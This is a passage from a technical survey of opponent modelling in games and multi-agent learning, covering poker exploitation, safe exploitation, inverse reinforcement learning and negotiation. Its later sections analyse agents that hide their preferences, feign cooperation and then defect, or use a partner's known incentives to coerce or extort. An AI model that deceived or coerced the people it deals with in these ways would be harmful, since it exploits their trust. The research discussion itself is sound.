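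In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted Nash response is to choose uniformly when q is below two thirds. When q is between two thirds and five sixths, it is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and above five sixths it is always to play paper. A player who expects the old behaviour 75 per cent of the time should therefore play the mix of paper and rock.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. If one did, it would do better against the part of the opponent's play that follows the model and no worse against the part that is free to hurt it. It would then be a better reply in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response couldn't have been an equilibrium policy there.

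McCracken and Bowling had already proposed in 2004 finding the best policy within a fixed limit on losses, but the computation was practical only for rock-paper-scissors. An ordinary equilibrium solver can compute a restricted Nash response after one change to the game: before each hand, a hidden chance event decides whether the opponent must follow the model. For a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em with about 6.45 billion states, the computation took less than a day on one processor.

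To build their models, Johanson and colleagues typically recorded 5 million hands of each program playing against a trivial program that called and raised at random. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model, choosing q so that the restricted response could lose only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table gives winnings in the same unit, in which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

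| Program modelled | Equilibrium policy against it | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, average over eight programs | Restricted response, average over eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |

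The best responses did very well against the programs they were built for and badly against most others. A60 was a failed experiment that a good opponent could beat by over 2,000, yet every best response built for a different program lost to it. The restricted responses won less against the programs they were built for, much less in the case of A60 and A80, but none of them lost on average over the eight programs. The equilibrium policy, which uses no model, averaged 56 over the same programs, more than the restricted responses to PsOpti4 and A80.

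Even a small error in the model hurt the best responses. S1239 and S1399 come from the same equilibrium solver, stopped after different numbers of iterations. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted responses to S1399 and S1239 won 105 and 111 against S1239, respectively. Restricted responses apparently rely on weaknesses that the two programs share.

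Later versions of the method set q separately for each information set, so that the response relies on the model most where the agent has the most observations. This addresses the failure in hand 1,006 of the poker match described earlier, where the program bluffed because of a prediction based on almost no data.

### Choosing a response by its results

Johanson and colleagues also used their responses as a portfolio. During 1,000-hand matches, an algorithm called UCB1 chose among the responses to four programs without identifying which program it was facing. For each response, UCB1 adds the average winnings so far to a bonus that is larger for responses it has tried less often, then picks the response with the highest total.

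Against the four modelled programs, the portfolio of best responses and the portfolio of restricted responses both won more on average than the equilibrium policy. But the best responses' advantage came entirely from their results against A80, and they did worse than the equilibrium policy against the other three. The more realistic test was against Bluffbot and Monash, two competition programs that were not used to build the responses. The restricted responses won more than the equilibrium policy against them, while the best responses did poorly.

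Poker winnings are a noisy guide to which response is best. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by 10 thousandths of a small bet per hand needs over a million hands to be 95 per cent certain of finishing ahead. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so 1,000 hands would reliably reveal only a gap of about 300 thousandths. UCB1 therefore spends much of a match playing responses that may be wrong, which favours a portfolio of responses that lose little when they are wrong.

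### Exploiting without risking a loss

A player using a restricted Nash response accepts a limited expected loss, while one using safe exploitation accepts none. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to exploit the opponent while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average, which equilibrium play also guarantees.

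*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game in expectation. This is possible in games where the opponent can make "gifts", meaning mistakes that lower its expected payoff even against an equilibrium policy. The agent can then depart from equilibrium, as long as it risks no more than it has gained from these gifts.

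Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because uniform play earns 0 whatever the opponent does. Suppose, though, that a player who fails to choose in time forfeits a point. After the opponent forfeits once, the agent can play paper for one round and at worst fall back to 0. It could instead play the mixture of paper and rock for three rounds, risking a third of a point in each. If its model is right, the agent can expect to earn 0.3 from the single round of paper, or 0.5 in total from the three rounds of the mixture.

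Lucky wins don't count as gifts. Suppose an agent plays two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly in the first. If it wins, it plays paper in the second, and otherwise it chooses uniformly again. An opponent that knows this plays scissors in the second round. The agent then loses its point back whenever it wins the first round, but on average doesn't recover the point when it loses, so it expects to lose a third of a point overall. To avoid this, the agent has to measure a gift by what the opponent's choice was worth on average, rather than by the result of the round.

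Poker contains gifts, such as folding the best possible hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Methods that risked what they had gained from gifts won significantly more than those that only chose among equilibrium policies. Against strong opponents that changed their play, all the safe methods also did better than an unrestricted best response.

These algorithms have worked in small games, where the equilibrium is typically known. In no-limit Texas hold'em, programs can only use an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game, which a perfect opponent could already beat. Jeary and Turrini extend safe exploitation to such approximate equilibria. Some search methods for large games have a related aim, that using an opponent model should not make the agent more exploitable.

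When interests only partly conflict, the worst case is less informative, since an opponent might have to hurt itself to bring it about. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the designer set how confident the agent is in its prediction and how much risk it will tolerate. Their method uses both numbers to choose a policy between a best response to the prediction and a policy with a good worst case. An opponent can also exploit an adaptive agent by holding out for an unfair share, as the extortionate learners did. In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) give their agent a specialised algorithm for each class of opponent. When the agent finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome, which removes the opponent's incentive to exploit it.

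### Switching between exploitation and caution

An agent can also learn from its rewards when to rely on its model, as in GSCU, which Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*. Before play, GSCU learns embeddings of opponent policies and trains a single response policy that takes an embedding as input, so the agent does not need a set of separate responses. During play, it updates a probability distribution over the current opponent's embedding without having to assign the opponent to one type.

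The agent also has a fixed conservative policy, and an adversarial bandit algorithm chooses between this policy and the greedy response to the inferred embedding. The algorithm favours whichever option has earned more reward but keeps trying the other. Even if the opponent changes its behaviour, the algorithm has a guaranteed limit on its regret, the difference between the reward the agent earned and what it could have earned with a comparison strategy, such as using the better option throughout. Fu and colleagues derive a better regret bound for switching than for keeping to either policy. GSCU outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

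Despite the method's name, a bandit algorithm chooses between the two policies based on their rewards, not on how sure the agent is about the embedding. This helps when an opponent outside the training set produces a sharp but mistaken posterior, because the greedy policy's poor rewards will still push the agent towards caution. However, the agent has to receive those poor rewards first, and an opponent that switches often can switch again before the agent adapts.

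*Exp3.P-based Autonomous Decision Algorithm against Non-stationary Opponents with Partially Known Policies* (2025) develops a similar design for an agent that knows only some of the policies its opponents may switch between. This agent also learns an embedding and a response policy conditioned on it, with the aim of earning higher rewards while keeping regret bounded.

### Searching with a model that adapts

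*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines an embedding-like summary of the opponent with search. Its system, OMIS, is a transformer that takes records of the opponent's play as input and adapts to the opponent without changing its weights. The actor proposes the agent's actions, the imitator predicts the opponent's, and the critic estimates future reward. To train these parts, Jing and colleagues computed a best response to each of ten opponent policies, then recorded games between each best response and its opponent. The actor learned to copy the best responses, the imitator to copy the opponents, and the critic to predict the returns.

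During play, OMIS chooses each action as follows:

1. It simulates taking each legal action several times, with the imitator choosing the opponent's moves and the actor choosing its own later ones.
2. After a few steps, it stops each simulation and uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return.
3. It averages the results for each action and finds the action with the highest average.
4. It takes that action if the estimated return is large enough in absolute value, and otherwise follows the actor.

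The last step is included because the search is unreliable in some states. Removing this step noticeably lowered performance in a foraging game and in Overcooked. However, the size of the estimated return is only a rough measure of confidence, because a badly mistaken imitator can also produce large estimates.

Jing and colleagues tested OMIS in those two games and in a chase where the agent flees from three predators. Over 1,200 episodes, the opponents switched to a randomly chosen policy every 20. OMIS earned more on average than the earlier methods, including DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA, in all three games, and its results varied less. The search improved on the actor alone even though the imitator was often wrong. The imitator correctly predicted 46 per cent of unseen opponents' actions in the chase, 56 per cent in foraging and 64 per cent in Overcooked. For familiar opponents, the figures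 were 60, 63 and 80 per cent.

Adding search with a fixed, scripted opponent model sometimes made the same actor perform worse, particularly in Overcooked. Jing and colleagues suggest this was partly because the model didn't adapt, but the two versions also used different search methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

The OMIS paper also proves that search improves on the actor, but only against the opponent that OMIS has recognised. OMIS recognises an unseen opponent as the training policy with the most similar action probabilities. If the real opponent differs from that policy in an important situation, the proof doesn't rule out search doing worse than the actor.

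OMIS normally needs the environment's rules to run its simulations. When Jing and colleagues replaced the rules with a learned model, performance fell somewhat, but the search still beat the actor alone. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues point out that OMIS also has to see its opponents' actions during play. Jing and colleagues tested only games without hidden information, and they expect opponents that keep learning to be harder than ones that switch between fixed policies.

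### Strong programs without opponent models

Some of the best-known game-playing programs did not model the particular opponent they faced. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched ahead as if its opponent played AlphaGo's own strong policy. Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, approximated an equilibrium. Poker programs of this kind usually treat each hand separately, even over thousands of hands against the same person.

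They can do this because, as *Securing Equal Share* (2024) explains, an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't lose on average, even to an opponent that is looking for its weaknesses. A program that only has to win, by any margin, can therefore wait for its opponent's mistakes. The best human players make fewer exploitable mistakes than a program like A60, and a match may be too short to reveal them. A program that tried to exploit them would also become exploitable itself. Against a weak opponent such as A60, however, a program this cautious gives up most of the possible winnings.

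An agent may also gain more from improving its own play than from modelling its opponents. Baier and Kaisers argue that in games with several players, the agent's own actions often affect its score much more than good predictions of the others do. Their version of tree search, reviewed in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), groups situations by the agent's own past moves and ignores the opponents' moves. The review notes that complex tactical situations are an exception.

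The equilibrium guarantee covers only two players with directly opposed interests. With three or more players, an agent can follow its part of an equilibrium and still lose if the others don't follow theirs. Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 without adapting to them individually. When an agent works with a partner, playing more cautiously doesn't help it find out which of several equilibria the partner has in mind.

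## Whether motives matter once behaviour is predicted

Most methods that infer an opponent's goals use them to predict its actions. If an agent could make the same predictions without the goals, it might seem to have no reason to infer them. This redundancy argument has two premises:

1. The opponent affects the modelling agent only through its actions. In a stochastic game, the agent's reward and the next state depend on the current state and on what both agents do. Nothing else about the opponent enters the formulas.
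2. The opponent's full policy gives the probability of each of its actions after every history.

An agent that knows its opponent's full policy can calculate a best response, and learning the opponent's motives wouldn't change that response. If one opponent plays tit-for-tat out of fairness and another out of fear, the same reply is best against both.

If an agent knows its opponent's full policy and cares only about the opponent's actions, it doesn't need to know the opponent's motives. This conclusion has practical uses, but an agent never has the full policy, and some agents care about more than the opponent's actions.

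### Different motives, same behaviour

Two models of an opponent are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same policy. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) uses this idea to reduce the number of models an agent has to consider. Its example is a simulated classroom in which a bully decides whether to pick on a victim. An onlooker may laugh, and the teacher may scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. The bully models the teacher with three weights, one for how much she cares about each student. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and sum to one, there are 66 possible models of the teacher.

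The teacher can respond in seven ways to each of the four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker do, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. Pynadath and Marsella calculated what each of the 66 teachers would do and kept one teacher for each distinct policy. They repeated this for 66 kinds of bully, which differed in how much they cared about their own power, the onlooker's approval and hurting the victim. Each bully needed to distinguish only four or five teachers. Across all 4,356 pairs of bully and teacher, the teachers used eight policies.

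Pynadath and Marsella then merged models that predict different behaviour, provided that confusing them would not lower the modelling agent's expected utility. They call such models utility equivalent. For example, a bully that cares only about hurting the victim doesn't mind punishment, so it can ignore whether the teacher would punish it. This step left two to four models of the teacher for each kind of bully. Seven kinds of bully could stop modelling the teacher if they accepted a loss of up to 10 per cent of their expected utility. Another kind could lose up to half by dropping even one of its four remaining models.

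Most differences between the teachers' motives therefore did not matter to the bully, as we would expect from the redundancy argument. But the bully had to know the motives to find this out, because it calculated each teacher's policy from her weights. Comparing complete policies also becomes impractical in longer games, because the trees describing them grow exponentially with the number of steps (Zeng et al., 2011, *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*). Zeng et al. compare only the first part of each tree, together with the beliefs the opponent would hold at the end of that part.

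### When the agent has only a record of play

The modelling agent normally knows only what the opponent did after the histories that occurred, whereas a full policy would specify its behaviour after every possible history. If a wall moves, a model based on action counts still predicts the old route, while an agent that has inferred the opponent's goal can predict a new one, as in the corridor example with the closed door.

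Even in this case, the goal is redundant for an agent that already has the full policy, provided the state includes the positions of the walls. But to learn that policy from action counts, the agent would have to watch the opponent with the walls in many different positions. With the goal and a planner, it could predict the opponent's actions for all of them.

Inferring an opponent's goal doesn't always give better predictions. An opponent may keep to its old route out of habit after the layout changes, in which case counts of its past actions predict its behaviour better than a planner based on its goal. If the opponent does change route, a neural network trained on many layouts may also predict the new one. Inferring goals therefore helps most when the agent has seen little of the opponent and the surroundings have changed in a way that its data don't cover.

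Motives can also help predict how an opponent will learn. Its current policy doesn't show what it will do after its next update, which is why LOLA needs the opponent's rewards.

### Bargaining

In a negotiation, an agent has to find an offer that the other side will accept. Suppose two agents disagree over two issues, such as price and delivery date. Each agent scores each issue from 0 to 1 according to how far it gets its way, then combines the two scores using its own weights. The first agent's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the second's are 0.3 and 0.7.

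| Deal | Value to first agent | Value to second agent |
|---|---|---|
| They split each issue equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first gets its way on issue 1, the second on issue 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The first gets its way on issue 2, the second on issue 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both agents do better by trading whole issues than by splitting each one, provided each gets the issues it values more. If the first agent assumes that the second has the same weights as its own, it will miss this opportunity, because any deal worth x to the first agent will seem to be worth 1 − x to the second, with no joint gain from trading.

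A selfish negotiator that knew which offers its opponent would accept wouldn't need to know the weights the opponent gives to each issue. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains that it could look for the acceptable offer it likes best. But a negotiation over five issues with five options each has 3,125 possible offers and may last only 20 rounds, so most offers will never be made. An agent that knows the weights can estimate how much the opponent would like these untried offers. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating program that models the opponent's preferences and strategy separately. It estimates the preferences from how often each option appears in the opponent's bids, and uses them to decide when to make concessions.

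To infer an opponent's preferences from its bids, a program must assume something about the opponent's strategy, as Hindriks and Tykhonov's does. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) assumes a target utility for the opponent in each round, based on how negotiators typically concede over time.

Suppose the first agent assumes the second is currently aiming for 0.7, and the second offers to give up issue 1 in return for issue 2. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, this offer is worth 0.7 to the second agent, which matches the assumption. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is worth 0.3. The offer therefore supports the first pair of weights. But if the second agent had already lowered its target to 0.3, the same offer would support the second pair.

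### Caring about the other agent

The redundancy argument's first premise fails when the modelling agent has preferences about the opponent's internal state. Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a teacher who would rather her students liked her than feared her, even if they would obey her either way. Two models of the students that predict the same behaviour can therefore still differ in ways that matter to her.

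An agent may also care how well the other agent does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the reward of agent i in a group of n agents as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ / (n − 1)] Σₖ rₖ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own intrinsic reward and the sum covers the intrinsic rewards of the others. The altruism level λᵢ is zero for a selfish agent and negative for one that wants the others to do badly. At λᵢ = 1, the agent cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own.

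Unless λᵢ is zero, the agent's reward depends directly on the others' rewards, so knowing their policies is not enough to maximise it. For example, suppose a polite guest always finishes and praises whatever the cook serves. The cook can predict this behaviour perfectly without knowing whether the guest prefers soup or salad, but a cook who wants the guest to enjoy the meal needs to know which one the guest prefers.

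### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Even when motives would be useful, an agent may be unable to infer them from behaviour, however much it observes. If an opponent's reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for it. An agent that assumes only that its opponent is optimal therefore cannot rule out a reward of zero, whatever the opponent does.

The exponential rule from inverse planning avoids this problem, because an opponent with zero reward would choose all its actions equally often. The rule also makes the frequency of mistakes informative. If the opponent steps left 88 per cent of the time and right 12 per cent, then β times the difference in value between the two steps is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. But the difference could be 2 with β = 1, or 1 with β = 2, so the observer can't measure how strongly the opponent prefers left without knowing β, which describes how reliably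 it chooses the better action.

Reward shaping produces less obvious alternatives. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the game, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, o, s′) = R(s, o, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The opponent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. The return from any path therefore changes only by the value of Φ at the starting state, so the same policies remain optimal.

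Suppose an opponent is one step from a doorway, with food one step beyond it. The opponent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the food, which ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Under the shaped reward, the opponent gets 0.9 for entering the doorway, 0 for going on to the food, −0.1 for waiting in the doorway and −1 for turning back. Walking to the food has a return of 0.9 under both rewards, and nobody could tell from the opponent's behaviour whether it wants food, as the original reward describes, or likes entering doorways, as the shaped reward describes.

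*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that remain possible lead to the same result in the intended use. Both rewards in the doorway example predict the same behaviour, even if a wall moves, but a helper might act differently depending on which one it inferred. Suppose the helper can choose whether the opponent starts at the doorway or one step before it. These starting points are worth 1 and 0.9 to the opponent under the true reward, but 0 and 0.9 under the shaped reward. A helper that had inferred the shaped reward would therefore choose the start one step before the doorway, which is worse for the opponent.

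Other ambiguities also affect prediction. Suppose a lever opens the left or the right door with equal probability, and the opponent gets 1 if the left door opens and 0 if the right one does. Pulling the lever is worth 0.5 on average. It would be worth the same if the rewards were swapped, so the opponent's behaviour doesn't show which door it wants. If the lever is then changed to always open the left door, pulling it is worth 1 under the original rewards and 0 under the swapped ones.

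Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the environment's transitions change, the earlier behaviour may put no limits on the learned reward's predictions. This qualifies the moved-wall example, where the goal gave a useful prediction because the observer had already assumed that the opponent wanted a piece of food. The result applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, and doesn't hold in this form if they depend only on the state and the action.

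### Separating motives from mistakes

The examples so far assume that the opponent pursues its reward well, or makes mistakes according to a known rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π, and many pairs qualify. They always include:

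- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Every reward function fits an opponent's policy when paired with a suitable planner. An opponent that keeps walking away from food may dislike food and be good at avoiding it, or like food and be bad at finding it.

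Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No matching pair can be much simpler than π, because a short program can compute π from any matching pair. A program for any of the three pairs above needs only a few more lines than one for π, so all three are close to the minimum and differ little in complexity.

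A realistic account of a person needs more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore tends to select a wrong one. This step of the argument is partly informal, because nobody has precisely defined a realistic account, and the length of a program depends on the programming language.

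Simplicity is also no basis for choosing between a pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the opposite of R and pursues the opposite of what it wants. The two pairs produce the same policy in every environment, so observing the agent in new situations doesn't help tell them apart. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict the agent, but if the agent wants R, a helper that inferred −R would work against the agent.

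Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that people share such assumptions.

### Several agents and one observed equilibrium

With several agents, an observer also has to work out how each would respond if the others behaved differently. Suppose two hunters each get a payoff of 5 for catching a stag together, 1 for hunting hares and 0 for hunting a stag alone. An observer who sees both hunt stags can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to hares while the other hunts stags.

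*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives alternative payoffs that fit this observation. Each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stags, 0 if only one does and −1 if both hunt hares. Hunting stags is then better whatever the other hunter does, so the observer would expect a hunter to keep hunting stags after its partner switches to hares, whereas with the real payoffs it would switch too.

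Knowing the real payoffs wouldn't be enough to predict what the hunters do either, because both hunting stags and both hunting hares are equilibria of the real game. The observer has to watch the hunters to find out which one they play.

The same problem can arise when an observer sees an opponent respond to only one policy. Suppose rangers patrol a site half the time, and a poacher gets a payoff of 2 there when they are absent and 0 when they are present, for an average of 1. A second poacher, who gets 1 there whether or not the rangers are present, would choose the site just as often. If the rangers start patrolling it all the time, the first poacher's average payoff falls to 0 while the second's stays at 1.

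*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games, no method that observes replies to a single fixed policy can reliably choose a nearly optimal new policy, even with unlimited data.

### Opponents that hide what they want

An opponent may have a reason to mislead anyone who tries to infer its preferences. Suppose the first negotiator in the earlier example looks for an efficient deal that both sides value equally. If the second honestly reports its weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it gets everything it wants on issue 2 and a little of what it wants on issue 1, and the deal is worth 0.73 to each. If the second instead pretends to care equally about both issues, the first concedes more on issue 1, and the deal is worth 0.77 to the second but only 0.62 to the first.

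Misrepresentation can also cause conflict that neither side wants. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) reviews explanations for why rational agents might go to war. One is that each side has private information about its prospects in a conflict and an incentive to misrepresent it.

Suppose two countries both value a territory at 10. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each country 2. War is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the first and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the second, so both would prefer a division that gives them more than 4 and 2 respectively. If the first country convinces the second that it could fight at no cost to itself, it can insist on 6 instead of 4. But if both exaggerate enough about how much war is worth to them, they may find no division that seems acceptable to both, and fight.

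Agents that predict only actions can fall for deception too. If an opponent cooperates to gain trust and plans to defect when the stakes are high, the defection is part of its full policy but has not yet appeared in its play. An agent that considers what the opponent might gain by defecting at least has a reason to doubt that the cooperation will last.

### Narrowing the possibilities

An observer can rule out more rewards by watching the opponent in a wider range of situations. In the poaching example, the rangers could patrol the site constantly for a while and see whether the poacher leaves. Bergerault and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses such tests. In each round, the leader (the agent that commits to a policy first) picks the policy that should reveal most about the follower's reward, given the current estimate, then uses the follower's response to update that estimate.

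The loss from using the estimated reward falls roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the algorithm did about as well as or better than the alternatives, even though some of those learned from examples of equilibrium play. However, it assumes that the follower simply responds to each policy. A poacher who recognised the test might instead stay away from a valuable site to mislead the rangers.

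*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) distinguishes changes in how the environment responds to actions from changes in the rivals' policies. If the payoffs could take any values, an observer needs both kinds of change to identify them, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. With M states and B combinations of rivals' actions, the observer must see at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up, and at least two sets of transition probabilities. For two states and one rival with two actions, the minimum number of policies is three.

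An observer may meet these minimums and still learn very little. A rival that enters a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 has three different but almost identical policies. If the differences between policies are ten times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or about 10,000 times as much for payoffs that depend on what two rivals do together.

Liu and Lin studied this problem in US airline data. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the observations in which both it and American appeared on a route, so the data contain little evidence of how American behaves when Southwest is absent. Even for the best-measured effect of a rival, the range of uncertainty was about six times as wide as the full range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the uncertainty to the width of the observed range would take about 35 times as much information.

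Different partners can also provide the variation. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that the same action might come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate someone. A cook who passes a colleague an onion may care about the colleague or just want the soup finished. Watching the cook with different colleagues can help separate these motives, because an altruistic cook will adapt to what each colleague wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under certain conditions, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups reveals its altruism level exactly and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

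Researchers tested an AI agent in a version of Overcooked with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom worked at a time. The agent inferred the cooks' rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one cook and tried to act with various levels of altruism towards the other. The researchers compared the remaining cook's results with the results the cook got when working with an agent that knew the true rewards. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error was 0.025 when the recordings covered all three pairs of cooks and 0.330 when they covered only one pair. With an inverse Q-learning method, making the agent more altruistic didn't help the cook and sometimes did harm.

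More varied observations don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so the observer also has to assume something about how rational the agents are. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that each agent is rewarded partly for keeping its choices random, which leads to the same exponential rule as before. With enough randomness, a game such as the stag hunt has only one equilibrium, so the observer doesn't have to work out which one the agents are playing. Stating the assumption lets others judge whether it fits the agents. It fits people poorly when their errors are systematic, because the observer will then take a repeated error for a preference.

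Villin and Dimitrakakis relax this assumption by requiring only that the agents' policies be close to optimal. In randomly generated three-player games, their method had an altruism error of 0.024, compared with 0.040 for a version that assumed exact equilibrium play. But the simulated agents followed the exponential rule, so the results don't show how well the method would handle human biases.

The observer can also accept that several rewards remain possible. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) keeps every reward that fits the observed equilibrium instead of choosing one. An agent can then check whether its best decision depends on which reward is correct. The two possible poachers respond identically if the rangers keep patrolling half the time, so the rangers need to tell them apart only if they are considering a change. Pynadath and Marsella's bully likewise ignored differences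 between teachers that didn't affect its own results.

### Cooperation, threats and manipulation

Research on cooperative AI looks for ways to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary of a paper that Allan Dafoe co-wrote, lists the main capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities; communication; the ability to make commitments; and institutions such as norms and laws. Understanding each other's incentives lets the two negotiators find the deal worth 0.8 and 0.7.

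An agent can also use the same knowledge against its partner. If the first negotiator knows the second's weights and knows that the second will accept any deal worth 0.5, it can keep all of issue 1 and two sevenths of issue 2. The deal is then worth 0.86 to the first agent and 0.5 to the second. The first agent can also use the weights to work out which threat would hurt most, since issue 2 is worth 0.7 to the second agent and issue 1 is worth 0.3. According to the GovAI summary, some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, and agents may find it hard to learn one without the other.

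Clifton counts extortion among the potentially disastrous failures of cooperation. Carrying out a threat harms the target and usually leaves the threatener worse off too. One proposed defence is a surrogate goal, an additional goal that an agent adopts so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent or its designers originally cared about. This works only if the threatener believes the agent really cares about the surrogate goal.

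Recognising manipulation also requires knowing a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates a person when it steers them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. For example, a shop might place sweets beside the till to tempt dieters. If a dieter buys some, an observer must decide whether the dieter wanted the sweets or gave in to temptation before applying this definition.

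## Experiments comparing what to predict

Most experiments in this field compare complete methods, which differ in their networks, training data and tuning as well as in what they predict. When one method outperforms another, it is therefore hard to tell how much the prediction target contributed. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 change the target while keeping most of the agent the same, or test whether the agent needs a prediction target at all.

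### Four targets in four games

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues call their method MIX. It has four encoders, each with its own prediction target:

- the opponent's next action;
- what the opponent currently observes;
- the state of the game one or two steps later;
- the modelling agent's own total reward over the next few steps.

During play, the encoders receive only the agent's own observations and actions. Each encoder learns from its own prediction errors, while the gate that combines the four embeddings learns from the agent's reward. The gate can therefore ignore an encoder whose predictions are accurate but don't help the agent.

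The reasoning behind the reward target is that much of what an opponent does makes no difference to the agent, and an embedding that predicts rewards can leave it out. The researchers train this encoder with a contrastive loss. The embedding z has to pick out R, the reward total that really followed, from the totals Rⱼ that followed other moments in the training data:

L = −log [ exp(f(z, R)) / Σⱼ exp(f(z, Rⱼ)) ].

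Here f scores how well an embedding matches a total, and the sum includes R itself. With four candidates and equal scores, the loss is 1.39. If the true total scores 2 and the others score 0, the loss falls to 0.34. The same encoder performed noticeably worse in a predator-prey game when trained with squared error.

The researchers tested MIX in that game and three others. In predator-prey, the agent is the prey and sees the three predators only when they are close. It gains a point for touching exactly one predator and loses a point for touching several at once. In Kuhn poker, an episode lasts 33 to 50 hands, so the agent has time to learn its opponent's habits. In a foraging game on a 9 by 9 grid, two players compete for five pieces of food but must lift some of them together. In football, the agent must score against six players controlled by the game's built-in program. The agent sees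 the full state in foraging and football.

The baselines were LIAM, which predicts the opponent's action and observation; MeLIBA, which predicts actions; OMG, which predicts a future state; and an agent with no opponent model.

| Game | Familiar opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | MIX and LIAM did best | MIX and LIAM did best |
| Predator-prey | MIX did best | MIX matched or beat the rest |
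| Foraging | MIX did best, but OMG matched it unless opponents were very diverse | MIX matched or beat the rest, except that OMG did slightly better with the least diverse opponents |
| Football | MIX did best | Not tested |

The gaps between methods generally grew as the opponents became more diverse. Against the least diverse predators, OMG did worse than the agent with no model.

These rankings compare whole methods. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the same policy network one of MIX's embeddings at a time. The reward target did best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in Kuhn poker, probably because a short run of rewards there depends heavily on the luck of the cards. The best targets in Kuhn poker were the opponent's observation, which includes its card, and the future state. Predicting the next action generally worked poorly but was highly competitive in football.

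Each target, used alone, did poorly in at least one game. MIX matched the best of them in predator-prey, beat them all in foraging and football, and fell slightly behind the observation target in Kuhn poker. A designer who knows which target suits a game may therefore need only one encoder. MIX still involves some guesswork, because the researchers tuned how far ahead it predicts rewards, from two steps in Kuhn poker to ten in football.

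### How much memory explains

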